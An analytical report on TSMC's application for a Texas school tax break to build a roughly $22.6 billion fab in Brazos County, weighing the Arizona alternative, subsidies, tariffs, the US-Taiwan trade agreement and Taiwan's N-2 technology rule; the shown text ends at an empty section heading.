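At $133,000 each, the 2,099 permanent jobs would pay about $279 million a year. 短新聞 gives a slightly higher average pay of about $136,000 for 2028, possibly because the two figures apply to different years. The investment comes to nearly $11 million per job, which is normal for a business that spends most of its money on machines.

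### Arizona as the alternative

In the application, TSMC describes the project as part of its search for a second advanced manufacturing campus in the United States, 黃 reports. TSMC acknowledges that the alternative, more land in Arizona, would come with an established workforce, suppliers, transport links and infrastructure. It also compares water and power supplies, available workers and room for long-term expansion. Its financial measures include return on invested capital, payback period and net present value.

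Net present value is what a project's future cash flows are worth today, minus its costs. A delay can reduce it by more than a tax break adds. Suppose the future profits of a finished fab are worth $30 billion on the day it opens, and TSMC discounts future money by 10% a year. Opening a year later would cost the company about $2.7 billion in value. The state estimates that TSMC would save $354.1 million in school taxes in Texas, according to GeekRadar, and the savings would be spread over a decade. Even if the fab were worth only a third of this hypothetical $30 billion, a year's delay would cost TSMC more than the tax break saved.

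A delay could count against either state, so the tax estimate alone cannot show which one TSMC would choose.

TSMC told the *Houston Business Journal* that its plan was not final and that it had filed the application to keep its communication with the community transparent, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*. That can only be part of the reason, since TSMC had to apply to get the tax break and could have talked to residents without filing anything.

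Mencinger's description of Arizona as on the back burner applies only to expansion beyond what TSMC has already promised there. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab six days after that article appeared.

### One fab or a first phase?

The $22.6 billion budget, about 8.5% of the Arizona pledge, suggests a single fab. TSMC's first three Arizona fabs averaged nearly $22 billion each under the 2024 plan, and the four or more plants added in July average at most $25 billion. To build two fabs in Brazos County on that budget, TSMC would have to spend only $11.3 billion on each, about half its usual US cost.

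GeekRadar and 黃 both report that the site could hold one or more fabs, while the county government said the application covered one. Both can be true if the $22.6 billion pays for the first fab and the land is large enough for others.

A fab at this price would probably be fairly large. In 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a 2 nm fab able to process 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion. If cost rises in proportion to capacity, $22.6 billion would pay for a capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month. The actual capacity could be lower, because American buildings cost more and tool prices have risen since then. TSMC could also install more tools after 2031, outside the budget period.

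The number of jobs also fits one fab. The 2,099 jobs in Brazos County are 40% more than the average of 1,500 per plant that TSMC expects in Phoenix, but too few for two such plants. A first fab in a new state would need its own managers, laboratories and maintenance teams, and the mask shop would need staff too, which could explain the extra jobs.

The best evidence for a larger campus is the size of the site. In Phoenix, TSMC plans 12 plants on 2,000 acres, or about 167 acres per plant. The Brazos County site covers five square miles, which could hold 19 plants at that density. Some of the land may be unsuitable for building, and TSMC would want space between its fabs and any neighbours, but no company needs that much land for one fab. The mask shop is further evidence, since its expensive machines could serve several fabs. TSMC also lists long-term expansion among the factors it is comparing.

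But spare land is cheap for a chipmaker. Even at the roughly $219,000 an acre that TSMC paid for its second Phoenix plot, 3,232 acres would cost about $708 million, or 3% of the Brazos County budget. Rural land in Texas should cost much less. TSMC could buy the whole site just to keep its options open.

The application therefore describes a single fab, which TSMC could later expand into a campus. It gives no budget or date for a second fab.

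### The Sherman proposal

Wang reported on 3 November that Texas development documents described two fabs in Sherman, at a total cost of $45 billion. Sherman is about 65 miles north of Dallas and more than 200 miles from the Brazos County site. The documents did not identify the manufacturer. Companies often hide their names at this stage, partly so that landowners do not raise their prices.

The $22.6 billion cost in the Brazos County application fits TSMC well, since the two Sherman fabs would average $22.5 billion each, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Any company building leading-edge fabs would have to buy similar tools from the same few suppliers, so its costs would be similar. A coincidence is even more likely if both companies rounded their estimates.

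The location and timing also make TSMC a plausible candidate. In September the Economic Daily News named Dallas as TSMC's leading candidate site, though the report was weakly sourced. Less than three weeks before Wang's article, Wei confirmed that the company had sent teams to Texas. The GlobalWafers plant is also in Sherman.

Few other companies could afford the project. Texas Instruments already has a campus in Sherman, but it makes simpler chips there on older nodes. It had earlier planned to spend up to $40 billion on four fabs, less than half as much per fab as in the new proposal. Samsung, Intel and Micron build more expensive fabs, but each has an unfinished American site where it could expand first. Unlike these companies, TSMC was publicly looking for a new location in Texas.

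A memory maker is probably the most credible alternative. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and a shortage has given memory makers a reason to expand. Nobody can rule out a memory maker from the price alone without knowing whether the Sherman fabs would make processors or memory.

The Brazos County application shows that by late November TSMC had gone far enough with plans for a different Texas site to ask for a tax break, which makes Sherman less likely to be its first choice. It doesn't show whether TSMC has compared the two sites and picked one or is still considering both.

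TSMC's application did not name Sherman as the alternative, but this is weak evidence that the company had no interest in the city. Arizona is a much more useful comparison for an applicant trying to show that a tax break matters, because another Texas site could qualify for the same kind of break. That would be true even if TSMC had also studied Sherman carefully.

TSMC is probably the most likely company behind the Sherman proposal, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a TSMC project. If TSMC is behind it, the documents would show that the company was planning for two fabs at once.

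### The filings and the reports of a larger campus

Public documents also describe much larger chip projects in the area, including Terafab, in neighbouring Grimes County, and America's Foundry Bryan. The latter, a subsidiary of the California startup Substrate, has sought tax abatements from Brazos County and the city of Bryan, next to College Station. CoStar's *California firm seeks tax breaks to build semiconductor plant in Texas* reports that its plan involves $108 billion of investment by 2064.

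| Project | Proposed investment | What the figure covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Brazos County | $22.6 billion | One fab, with production from 2031 | Recommended by the Comptroller |
| Unidentified manufacturer, Sherman | $45 billion | Two fabs | Proposed |
| Terafab, Grimes County | $120 billion | Four phases in each of two school districts | Eight state tax agreements signed |
| America's Foundry Bryan, Brazos County | $108 billion | Investment up to 2064 | Site not final when the company applied |

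The Terafab total is the sum of the eight agreements in the Texas Comptroller's list, which range from $6 billion to $24 billion each. The first phases in the two school districts total $16 billion, close to the $16.8 billion the governor announced in August. The first two phases in both districts total $55 billion, the same as the initial build-out in SpaceX's application to Grimes County. This supports the view that the governor's smaller figure covered only the start of the project and did not reflect a cut.

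SpaceX filed separate applications covering its whole plan, including phases it may not build for many years. TSMC's known application covers one project, though it could apply again for each later phase. The expectation of a six-fab campus is based on press reports and the size of the site, because no known TSMC filing covers the other five fabs.

Headline investment figures depend heavily on the period they cover. Under the Substrate plan, spending would total $108 billion by 2064, or less than $3 billion a year. The Brazos County budget averages about $4.5 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. If TSMC kept spending at that rate until 2064, it would invest about $172 billion, well short of $265 billion.

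TSMC would need 12 projects of the same size to pass $265 billion. The site might have room for them if TSMC built as densely as in Phoenix, but they would take a long time. In Arizona, TSMC broke ground on its first fab in April 2021 and its fifth in December 2026, an average of 17 months apart. At that pace, a Texas campus started in early 2027 would start its sixth fab in 2034 and its twelfth in 2042. TSMC could build faster, as it plans to in Arizona, but it would have to find tools and engineers for both states.

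If TSMC were also behind the Sherman proposal, its known Texas plans would rise to $67.6 billion for three fabs. That would make Bloomberg's report of a campus with several fabs look stronger, although the fabs would be at two separate sites. The filings would still not support nearly $200 billion of the Economic Daily News figure.

### Reactions in Brazos County

County officials confirmed TSMC's interest on 23 November. KBTX, a local television station cited by 謝, reported that the county would consider additional local tax incentives and hold a public meeting to answer residents' questions. Two days later, KXXV's *Town hall set as Brazos County considers potential TSMC chip facility* (2026) reported that officials had called a town hall meeting. The county's interest in offering more incentives suggests that its leaders want the project, but doesn't mean they have approved a particular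 tax abatement.

Construction would affect residents first. 短新聞 reports that the project would need about 18,000 construction workers at its peak in 2029, while 謝 reports more than 9,800 construction jobs. The smaller number may be an average over several years. A workforce of 18,000 would equal nearly 8% of the county's 2020 census population of about 234,000. Some workers would already live nearby, but thousands of others would need housing in a town where students rent much of the housing stock.

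Darko's report concerns groundwater, which was already a sensitive issue in the area. College Station, Bryan and Texas A&M have opposed plans to pump it to fast-growing communities near Austin. If the new fab needed as much water as TSMC's first one in Arizona, about 4.7 million gallons a day, it would use as much as 47,000 people do at home, assuming 100 gallons per person per day. College Station had about 120,000 residents in 2020.

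Recycling would reduce the fab's demand, and TSMC might be able to draw water from the Brazos River in addition to wells. Residents still have reason to ask about the long-term supply because the site is so large. A supply adequate for one fab may not support six, and the county would find it hard to refuse more water once thousands of people worked there.

短新聞, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that it is unclear which electric utility would serve the Texas site, and puts the Phoenix campus's power demand at about 1.9 gigawatts. That must refer to the completed campus, because TSMC's first fab there uses about 120 megawatts. 1.9 gigawatts across 12 plants averages nearly 160 megawatts each. A utility could probably plan for one such plant by 2031, but it would need to know about the others early enough to build power lines for them.

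The College Station school board will make the first formal local decision. It has scheduled a public hearing for 5 p.m. on 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). The board will also consider making the 3,232 acres a reinvestment zone, the area in which the tax agreement could apply. If the board and the governor both approve, TSMC will have the tax terms it requested but could still build in Arizona.

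## What public money could a Texas plant get, and what does applying commit TSMC to?

TSMC has asked Texas for a ten-year reduction in one school tax. The state estimates that this would save the company $354.1 million, or about 1.6% of the $22.6 billion budget. A federal tax credit could be worth more than 20 times as much, but a fab started in 2027 would be too late to qualify unless Congress extends the deadline. The application does not commit TSMC to building anything, but it keeps the Texas option open for about a year.

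### How the school tax break works

Texas school districts levy one property tax to run their schools and another to repay debt. TSMC applied under the JETI programme, which reduces only the first, known as the maintenance and operations tax. For ten years, from 2032 to 2041, the district would apply this tax to half the value of the fab's eligible buildings and tools. TSMC would still pay the debt tax on their full value. GeekRadar reports that the company left land out of its list of eligible property.

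State law also exempts a project from this operating tax during construction, and the Comptroller's estimate of a $354.1 million saving is consistent with that. If the whole saving came from ten years at half the tax, the full tax for those years would be $708.2 million. The state estimates the full tax over 20 years at $759.3 million, so only $51.1 million would be left for the other ten years. But the tax for 2042 alone is about $35 million, so some of the saving must come before 2032.

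Suppose the eligible property is worth $10 billion in a given year and the operating tax is 70 cents per $100 of value, a round figure in the usual range for Texas districts. TSMC would normally owe $70 million for that year, but the agreement would reduce that to $35 million.

The saving would shrink as the tools aged. At the same 70-cent rate, the state's $35 million estimate for 2042 implies that the property would be worth about $5 billion by then, less than a quarter of what TSMC paid for it. The total saving averages about $24 million a year from 2027 to 2041. Most of it would come after 2030, so it is worth less than $354.1 million in today's money.

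Other companies have asked for tax savings worth a similar share of their investment. One phase of Terafab would save $212.8 million on about $14.8 billion of investment, or 1.4%, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026). A $1.2 billion paper mill in Orange, Texas, would save 2.6%, based on figures in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology, and Innovation (JETI)* (2026).

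In a county with 100,000 to 249,999 people, such as Brazos, the programme requires a project to provide at least 35 jobs and $50 million of investment, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI)*. TSMC plans 60 times as many jobs and about 450 times as much investment.

### From application to signed agreement

The Comptroller reviews an application first, within 60 days. To recommend it, the office must find that the project is an eligible type, that it will bring in enough state or local tax over 20 years to offset the school tax lost, and that the company would not invest in Texas without the agreement. TSMC had passed this stage by 24 November.

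The governor and the school district must then both agree. The Texas State Auditor's Office says negotiations may take up to a year. In the letter for Terafab, the Comptroller said the recommendation would lapse if the parties did not sign within a year. Under the same terms, TSMC would have until late November 2027 to sign.

The process could go much faster. The Comptroller recommended the Terafab phase on 15 June, two rural school boards backed the project on 14 July, and the governor announced it on 6 August. At that pace, TSMC would have the governor's backing by mid-January. But the board's vote at the December hearing in College Station may not be its last. Leinfelder (2026) reported in *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* that the boards in Grimes County had to vote again once the agreements were final.

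Two conditions in the Terafab letter would matter to TSMC. The recommendation no longer holds if the company changes its application, so TSMC could not add a second fab to its application and keep the recommendation. The discount also does not cover any building that exists when the parties sign, which is a reason not to start construction before then.

A company that signs must also provide a performance bond, a financial guarantee that it will keep to the agreement. Terafab's bond is 10% of the estimated tax benefit, and at the same rate TSMC's would be about $35 million. The programme's rules also include a penalty for missing the job or wage requirement (TTARA, *JETI Act Final/Adopted Rules*, 2024).

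That penalty gives little protection against a fab that turns out smaller than promised, because the job requirement is usually the legal minimum. The Orange paper mill, for example, plans 189 jobs but has to create only 10. If TSMC's agreement follows the same pattern, the company could hire 1,000 people instead of 2,099 and still meet the requirement. A cheaper fab would get a smaller tax break, though, because the break is half the tax on the fab.

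### What an application proves

黃 reports that TSMC told Texas the state would be at a clear disadvantage to Arizona without the tax break. The programme's rules require every applicant to make that argument, though it may well be true.

Other chipmakers have made the same argument. In 2021 Samsung told the state that without a tax break it would probably build in Arizona, New York or South Korea (Community Impact, 2021). SpaceX wrote in its 2026 application that Terafab's return would fall below the company's minimum and that the project "would likely be relocated outside Texas", and it named Arizona as an example of a better location. But in the same application SpaceX described the Texas site as the primary location for full-scale production and said that prototype work in the state was already under way.

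The Comptroller accepted SpaceX's claim after reviewing the company's statements, confidential documents and news articles. The passages it quoted from the articles are about Musk's plans and residents' worries, and none mentions a rival site. The confidential documents may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check them, and they won't be able to check any private figures from TSMC either.

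The cost of applying is also weak evidence that TSMC will build. A $30,000 fee for a possible saving of $354.1 million is worth paying even if the chance of building is only about 1 in 12,000. Lawyers, engineers and site studies cost far more than the fee, but even at a total of $3 million, applying would make sense with a 1% chance of building. The application is stronger evidence than a site visit mainly because it puts TSMC's plan on the public record.

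TSMC can let the application lapse, or sign the agreement and then not build, in which case it would get no tax break because there would be no fab to tax. SpaceX said in its application that it would decide after each phase whether to build the next. There is no good figure for how often JETI applicants drop out. The programme is still young, and TSMC's application is number J0055 in a series that began in 2024.

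Samsung's case shows that a chipmaker may apply for tax breaks mainly to keep its options open. In 2022, shortly before Texas closed its previous tax-break programme, Samsung filed applications for 11 more fabs in the state, worth about $192 billion over two decades, but said it had no specific plans to build them. In late 2026 it was still recruiting for the Taylor fab it had announced in 2021. TSMC's application is more specific, with construction due to start within about a year.

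### Other money from Texas, and Arizona's offer

The school tax is only one of several possible sources of public money.

| Source | Possible value to TSMC | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School operating tax | $354.1 million in total | Comptroller recommends it; governor and district have yet to decide |
| County tax abatement | Up to about $40 million in a year when the property is worth $10 billion | County is considering incentives |
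| State semiconductor fund | Perhaps $30 million to $250 million, judging by grants to SpaceX and Samsung | No known request |
| Federal tax credit | Up to about $7.9 billion | New projects must start by 31 December |
| Federal grants | Unknown | TSMC's existing award covers Arizona only |

The county could match or exceed the school district's discount. The $40 million in the table assumes a full exemption from a county tax of 40 cents per $100, roughly Brazos County's recent rate. That would be generous, but neighboring Grimes County gave SpaceX a 100% exemption for 35 years despite opposition from most residents, according to Uko (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures 100% property tax exemption for planned $55 billion*.

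Texas also gives grants through its Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund. *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing thanks to public grants* (Cobler, 2026) reported that the state's legislature has put more than $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023. Samsung received $250 million for Taylor in 2025. KoMiCo, a South Korean company that cleans and coats parts for chipmaking tools, received $2 million towards a $36 million expansion near Austin, according to ADN America. The same share of TSMC's budget, 5.6%, would be nearly $1.3 billion. That would use up most of the legislature's funding, so TSMC should expect a much smaller percentage.

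Arizona reserved a $30 million state tax credit for TSMC in 2025, almost a quarter of the $125 million available that year, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Qualified Facility Annual Report CY25*. The same amount every year for ten years would total $300 million, close to the school tax saving in Texas. Phoenix also agreed in 2020 to spend about $205 million on roads, water pipes and sewers for TSMC's first campus.

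SpaceX called school operating tax the largest recurring cost difference between Texas and its rivals. That comparison leaves out an advantage of Texas, which has no ordinary corporate income tax, although it taxes business revenue after some deductions, while Arizona taxes corporate profits at 4.9%. TSMC would have to compare total taxes, so a property tax discount may matter less to its choice than the application implies.

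### The federal credit and its deadline

The largest subsidy would be the 35% federal tax credit for eligible buildings and tools. If TSMC's entire Brazos County budget qualified, the company would get back about $7.9 billion. TSMC would probably spend some of that budget on offices and other ineligible property, which would reduce the credit.

The credit is worth far more than anything Texas has offered, but construction must begin by 31 December 2026 to qualify. On the 2027 schedule in the application, the fab would get none of it without an extension. This makes Stan's October report that the Texas decision depended on an extension easier to believe.

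TSMC can meet the deadline without excavating the whole site in December. Treasury rules treat construction as begun once a company has either started significant physical work or spent at least 5% of the project's cost, provided it then keeps going. For the Brazos County project, 5% is about $1.1 billion, less than 2% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget. But a payment generally counts only if the goods arrive within a few months, and chipmaking machines are in short supply.

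Physical work would be simpler, but it would conflict with the state application, because TSMC could hardly start building before the district had voted and still claim that its decision to come depended on the tax break. Financially, though, it would be worth risking $354 million to secure $7.9 billion, so if TSMC had already settled on Texas, it would have a strong reason to start in December anyway. The 2027 date therefore suggests that the company has not decided, expects an extension, or has another way to qualify.

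The deadline may also favour Phoenix. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December, less than four weeks before the deadline, and under Treasury rules, several plants on one site can count as a single project. Later fabs on the existing campuses might therefore keep the credit. A new site in Texas would need its own construction start before the deadline, and so might a new plot in Arizona, the alternative in TSMC's application.

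Grants are less likely to help. TSMC's $6.6 billion award is for its first three Arizona fabs, and the government has already committed most of that programme's money. TSMC could ask for a share of any money that other chipmakers give up, but it has no announced award for Texas.

### Would the fab come anyway?

Critics of these deals argue that Texas pays companies for what they already intended to do. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, calls JETI a "corporate welfare program". Its predecessor, Chapter 313, expired in December 2022 amid concern about corporate welfare and unfairness between schools, according to Community Impact (2024).

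Some evidence supports the complaint. Nathan Jensen, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated in 2018 that 85% to 90% of Chapter 313 projects would have come to Texas without the tax break.

The state responds that JETI is stricter than Chapter 313. Companies often obtained waivers from the job requirement under Chapter 313, but JETI does not allow waivers, according to *Fiscal Notes*, a Comptroller's release reprinted in The Katy News. Applicants must also prove that the tax break is a compelling factor in their choice of site. The State Auditor found that the Comptroller's office had complied with the law.

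The ban on waivers is an improvement, but it doesn't affect a fab that has to create only 35 jobs. The compelling-factor test addresses the main criticism, but it relies heavily on evidence from the applicant. An audit of whether officials followed the procedure cannot show whether a project would have come without the subsidy.

The Comptroller's figures allow a rough test of the TSMC deal. If the tax break brings the fab to Texas, the public gains the $405.2 million in operating tax that TSMC would still pay over 20 years. If TSMC would have come anyway, the public loses $354.1 million. On those sums alone, the deal is worthwhile if the tax break has at least a 47% chance of changing TSMC's decision. If that chance is 15%, Jensen's more generous figure, Texas would lose about $240 million on average.

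This leaves out the gains from the debt tax, sales taxes and wages, as well as the cost of new roads and classrooms. Jensen's average may also be too pessimistic for a chip plant. Many Chapter 313 projects were wind farms, which need windy sites, whereas TSMC already has a working campus in another state where it could build instead. The chance that a tax break would affect TSMC's choice is therefore probably higher than 15%, though $354 million is small compared with the federal credit or the cost of a year's delay.

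The school board has less reason to worry about this than the state does. Texas guarantees each district a set amount per student and cuts its aid when local operating tax revenue rises, so the state bears most of the cost of the discount. Officials in the two Terafab districts said they would lose no money by approving the deal, Leinfelder reported. College Station would also collect the debt tax on the fab's full value, which would help it pay for new schools. The board therefore has a strong reason to approve the agreement even if it suspects that TSMC would come without one.

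## What do Washington and Taipei want, and what can they block?

Washington wants far more of the world's chips made in the United States, and Taipei wants TSMC's newest technology to stay in Taiwan. Neither government's rules favour Texas over Arizona. Washington can tax the chips TSMC makes elsewhere, but it cannot order the company to build a fab. Taipei has something closer to a veto, because TSMC needs its approval to send large sums abroad. Taiwan's technology rule would probably allow a Texas fab to make 2 nm chips in 2031, but not 1.4 nm ones.

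### US tariffs on imported chips

The US currently imposes tariffs on few imported chips. In December 2025 the US commerce secretary concluded that chip imports threatened national security, which allows the president to tax them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips took effect on 15 January 2026. It applies only to imports that do not help build up the US technology supply chain, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

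Imports for American data centres are exempt from the US semiconductor tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that $143.2 billion of computing equipment entered the country almost entirely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026. A 25% tariff would have cost importers about $36 billion, much of it falling on cloud companies building AI data centres. A government review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

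In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him calling the policy "targeted". These descriptions leave the tariff's scope unclear. The size of the exemption would matter a great deal to TSMC, which still makes most of its chips in Taiwan.

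A wider tariff could also make a Texas fab more expensive. The national security finding covers chipmaking equipment as well as chips. If Washington put a 25% tariff on that equipment, and TSMC imported half of the $14 billion worth planned for Brazos County, the project would cost $1.75 billion more. The same tariff would apply in Arizona, so it would strengthen the case for building in Taiwan without favoring Arizona over Texas.

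### The trade agreement and what has changed

The United States and Taiwan have no diplomatic relations, so they negotiate through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The two offices signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026 and a wider trade agreement on 12 February.

Under the memorandum, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwan's government will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, which help smaller suppliers borrow to follow TSMC abroad.

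TSMC's July addition to its Arizona pledge would cover 40% of the $250 billion in direct investment, or 80% if the $100 billion it announced in March 2025 also counts. The Brazos County fab would add another 9%, so Taiwan's government has a reason to welcome the fab.

In return, Washington agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and to give Taiwan's chipmakers favourable treatment under any future chip tariff. The day after the signing, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said the final chip tariff rates and quotas had not been settled, Focus Taiwan reported.

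On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose the general tariff. Washington replaced it with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries under another law, according to a timeline by Taiwan's central bank, 中央銀行 (2026). In July it put a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese products under Section 301, which deals with unfair trade practices. Cheng said that rate was not final because a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity was still open (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)).

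That investigation covers 16 trading partners and could lead to new tariffs. In late November, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said the investigation's report would inform the American decision but would not set the final rate (應, 2026, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*).

The court's ruling did not affect the chip tariff, which rests on a different law. But Washington has been slow to carry out the chip terms of the memorandum. The Federal Register's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026) put the terms for car parts, wood products and aircraft components into effect in May. As Taipei Times (2026) noted, the notice left out semiconductors, which were still under review.

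The February agreement had not entered into force at that point. Taiwan's legislature must review it first, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Even in force, it would offer limited protection. Under the text of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, either side can impose new tariffs to protect its economic or national security, or withdraw on six months' notice.

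Taipei has treated the chip terms as unsettled. Cheng asked Washington in May to clarify the quotas, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. In June she said she wanted the quotas and a list of exemptions settled before any broad chip tariff began, and that until they were, she preferred the tariff to come as late as possible (中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)).

### How a new fab would change TSMC's allowance

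The memorandum ties tariff relief to new American capacity. While a Taiwanese company is building a US fab, it may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it would pay a reduced rate on imports above that allowance. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Suppose the Brazos County fab could process 40,000 wafers a month, roughly what its budget might buy. The table assumes that Washington has put a 25% tariff on all advanced chips and that the chips on each wafer are worth $20,000 at customs.

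| | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free imports per month | 100,000 wafers | 60,000 wafers |
| Made in Texas per month | None | 40,000 wafers |
| Total tariff-free supply per month | 100,000 wafers | 100,000 wafers |
| Largest possible duty saved per year | $6 billion | $3.6 billion |

The total supply stays the same because the fab's output replaces the imports that lose their exemption. TSMC would also get the larger allowance years before the fab made any chips. If Washington approved a construction period from 2027 to 2031, the plan alone could protect TSMC's imports during the years when American customers are most short of chips.

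The savings in the table are upper limits. TSMC would save the full amount only if it imported that many chips and all of them would otherwise be subject to the tariff. Many processors go from Taiwan to other countries for assembly into servers before they reach the United States. The fact sheet does not specify how the rule would apply to chips inside a finished machine, or whether TSMC could pass its allowance to the customer that imports them.

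TSMC's Arizona fabs may also provide all the allowance it needs. If the three fabs under construction there each had the same capacity as the one in the example, and Washington approved them all, TSMC could already import 300,000 wafers a month duty-free. An extra allowance of 100,000 from Texas would help only if TSMC wanted to import more than that.

The rule counts capacity anywhere in the country, so a new Arizona fab would earn the same allowance as one in Texas. It gives TSMC a reason to build more in the United States, but no reason to build outside Phoenix. The rule also may not survive in this form. Lutnick's September remarks are consistent with the principle, but the May notice did not put the formula into effect.

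### The share Washington wants

American officials often describe their aim as a percentage. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan should each make half of the chips Americans need. When the two sides signed the memorandum in January, the goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply to the United States, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week in Review*. Cheng said in February that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity was impossible.

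The targets measure different things. The target of half the chips Americans need is a share of US demand, and the United States could reach it without taking production from Taiwan. Reaching 40% of Taiwan's supply, a share of the island's output, would require moving production or building an enormous amount of new capacity. The Commerce Department's fact sheet uses a third measure, the US share of world wafer production, which fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024.

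The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected differences over chip manufacturing to continue after the trade agreement (*U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*). The 40% goal is one example, since it does not appear in the fact sheets on either document or in the main text of the February agreement. Taiwan promised investment, measured in dollars, but did not promise a share of its production.

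No federal official is known to have publicly asked TSMC to choose Texas. In July the U.S. Department of Commerce promoted the new plants as an investment in Arizona, and Trump went to Phoenix for the December groundbreaking. A fab in either state would count equally towards Washington's goals, so federal officials have little reason to take sides. Texas officials have a reason to push for their state, but they can offer only local tax breaks and grants.

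### Taiwan's review of overseas investment

Taiwanese companies need approval from the Ministry of Economic Affairs before making large investments abroad. This requirement comes from the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which legislators strengthened in 2025. The ministry can refuse an investment that would harm national security or economic development, and it can attach conditions to one it approves.

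Taiwan's economics ministry has been approving TSMC's US investment in stages. By late September 2026 it had approved $44 billion since December 2020, about 17% of the $265 billion pledge, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). Nearly half of the approved amount came from a single decision in July that let TSMC put $20 billion into its Arizona subsidiary (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026)).

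The ministry therefore has many chances to object to the remaining $221 billion. TSMC would probably seek approval for a Texas fab in the same way, by asking to put more capital into TSMC Arizona, the subsidiary that applied for the Texas tax break. The ministry would need to know whether the money was for Arizona or Texas, because the subsidiary could spend it in either state.

The review has a gap because TSMC Arizona can use US loans and its earnings from chip sales, neither of which has to come from Taiwan as new capital. But a subsidiary that is still building most of its fabs could hardly pay for a $22.6 billion project alone. TSMC also has strong reasons not to evade the review, since Taiwan's government is its largest shareholder, with about 6%, and the company depends on the government for land, water and electricity at home.

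The trade agreement would require Taiwan both to review outbound investment for national security risks and to help its companies build chip plants in the United States. Washington has therefore endorsed the kind of review that could restrict a Texas fab. But if the ministry rejected the fab outright, Washington could accuse it of breaking the second commitment. The ministry could more easily defend approving the fab with limits on the technology.

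### Applying the N-2 rule to Texas

Taiwan limits which technology its chipmakers can use abroad. Under its N-2 standard, an overseas fab must use technology at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan. In late 2025, officials from Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council described this standard as stricter than the earlier one, which required a gap of one generation.

The formula is government policy and does not appear in the statute. After TSMC added to its Arizona pledge in July 2026, the government promised only to work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026), a looser commitment than a gap of exactly two generations.

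How a generation is defined matters a great deal for Texas, but there appears to be no published definition. A16, for example, falls between the full nodes N2 and A14, so it could be counted or left out. The number of generations also depends on whether the full node after A14 is in volume production by 2031, when the Texas fab was due to open. N3 entered volume production in late 2022, three years before N2. A14 is due in 2028, so at that pace the next full node would arrive in about 2031.

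| How officials count | Newest node in Taiwan in 2031 | Newest node allowed abroad | N2 in Texas? | A14 in Texas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nodes only | A14 | N3 | No | No |
| Full nodes only | A14's successor | N2 | Yes | No |
| A16 counts as a generation | A14 | N2 | Yes | No |
| A16 counts as a generation | A14's successor | A16 | Yes | No |

N2 passes in three of the four cases. It fails if officials count only full nodes and A14's successor is a year late. The fab could then be ready before TSMC had permission to use it as planned, because the application describes a fab for 2 nm or more advanced chips. A delay in Texas would make the rule easier to meet.

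A14 fails in every case. If each generation takes three years, Taiwan would be two full nodes past A14 in about 2034, and TSMC could then install it in Texas, in a second fab or by upgrading the first. TSMC could start sooner if officials counted technologies still in development, because N would then be a newer node.

The Arizona plans suggest that Taiwan will not apply the rule at its strictest. The second Phoenix fab should start making 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, when N3 will be only one full node behind N2. That fab complies only if officials count A16 as a generation and it is in production in Taiwan by then, if they use a looser test, or if they exempt fabs they approved earlier. TSMC also plans to make A16 chips in Phoenix by the end of the decade, which could be too early under the rule even if A16 counts.

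Officials also have to choose a date for the comparison. If the ministry reviewed the Texas fab in 2027 and looked only at what Taiwan was producing that year, it would have to reject N2. It could instead approve the investment on condition that the fab be two generations behind Taiwan when production began. TSMC would then be spending billions of dollars on the assumption that its next node in Taiwan would be ready on time.

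A Texas fab limited to N2 in 2031 could still serve many customers, because older nodes can sell well for years. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's 5 nm technology brought in 28% of its wafer revenue, six years after it entered volume production, according to 张. N2 accounted for only 8%. Customers who wanted the newest processors would have to buy them from Taiwan.

### Taiwan's ministers and Texas

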